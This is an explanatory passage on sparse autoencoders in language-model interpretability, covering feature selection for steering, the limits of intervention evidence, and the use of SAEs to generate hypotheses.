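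Part of the problem is how researchers choose units. They usually describe a unit by what activates it, which may differ from what it does to the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad and colleagues scored units separately on how well they detected a concept and how well they produced it, and found that few scored highly on both. After they discarded units with little effect on the output, steering improved two to three times and became competitive with supervised methods.

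*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders trained on three language models and found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between readability and usefulness for steering. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable of two randomly chosen autoencoders is also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so readability is a poor way to choose an autoencoder for steering.

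### When changing a unit changes the output

The best-known evidence for SAEs comes from an intervention. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held its activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They had identified the unit from the text that activated it, and its label also correctly predicted its effect on the output. This is stronger evidence than a readable description, because a unit could easily respond to text about a topic without making the model write about it.

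It is still limited evidence about normal use, because the model never produces this level of activity by itself. An intervention can also change the output for an unrelated reason. If researchers replace the activity $x$ with an edited reconstruction, they also delete everything that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the units:

$$x' = x + W(z' - z).$$

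Even a clean edit can work through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. As a simple illustration, suppose the activity has two directions. The first is −1 when the right answer is "no" and +1 when it is "yes", but it does not affect later layers. The second would affect later layers, but it is always 0 in normal use.

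Suppose a researcher suspects that the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ controls the answer. To test this, they replace the diagonal component of a "no" input, $(-1, 0)$, with that of a "yes" input, $(1, 0)$. The result is $(0, 1)$, so the second direction is now active and the answer may change to "yes". If it does, the edit has worked as the researcher predicted, even though the model never uses the diagonal in its normal decisions.

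Conversely, removing a unit that the model uses may have no effect if the model computes the same thing elsewhere. To show that a unit is part of a computation, researchers therefore also need to test what activates it in normal use, which later parts of the model respond to it and whether other routes could explain the effect.

### Looking for concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are poor detectors of known ones. The detection and steering tests begin with a known concept. A researcher who can label examples of that concept can train a classifier for it directly, so it is not surprising that an unsupervised method does worse. But an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without labels, so researchers can use it when they don't know what to look for.

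In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, such as news headlines, and selected the units that best predicted an outcome, such as how many readers clicked. A language model then turned each unit into a hypothesis in plain words. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as recent methods that relied on language models alone, and it needed far less computation.

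This use does not require the units to be real features of any network. Once researchers have put a hypothesis into words, they can use it to label new headlines and check whether it predicts clicks. A unit that mixes two features might still suggest a good hypothesis, and a bad hypothesis will fail the check.

The defence is weaker when researchers want to know what a language model itself computes, because they have no such simple check. A surprising unit can give them an idea to test with interventions, but failing to find a unit proves very little. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Llama 3 8B, 70% of the units found in the first run did not reappear in a second run with the same data. Someone who found no unit related to deception in one autoencoder might still find one in the next run.
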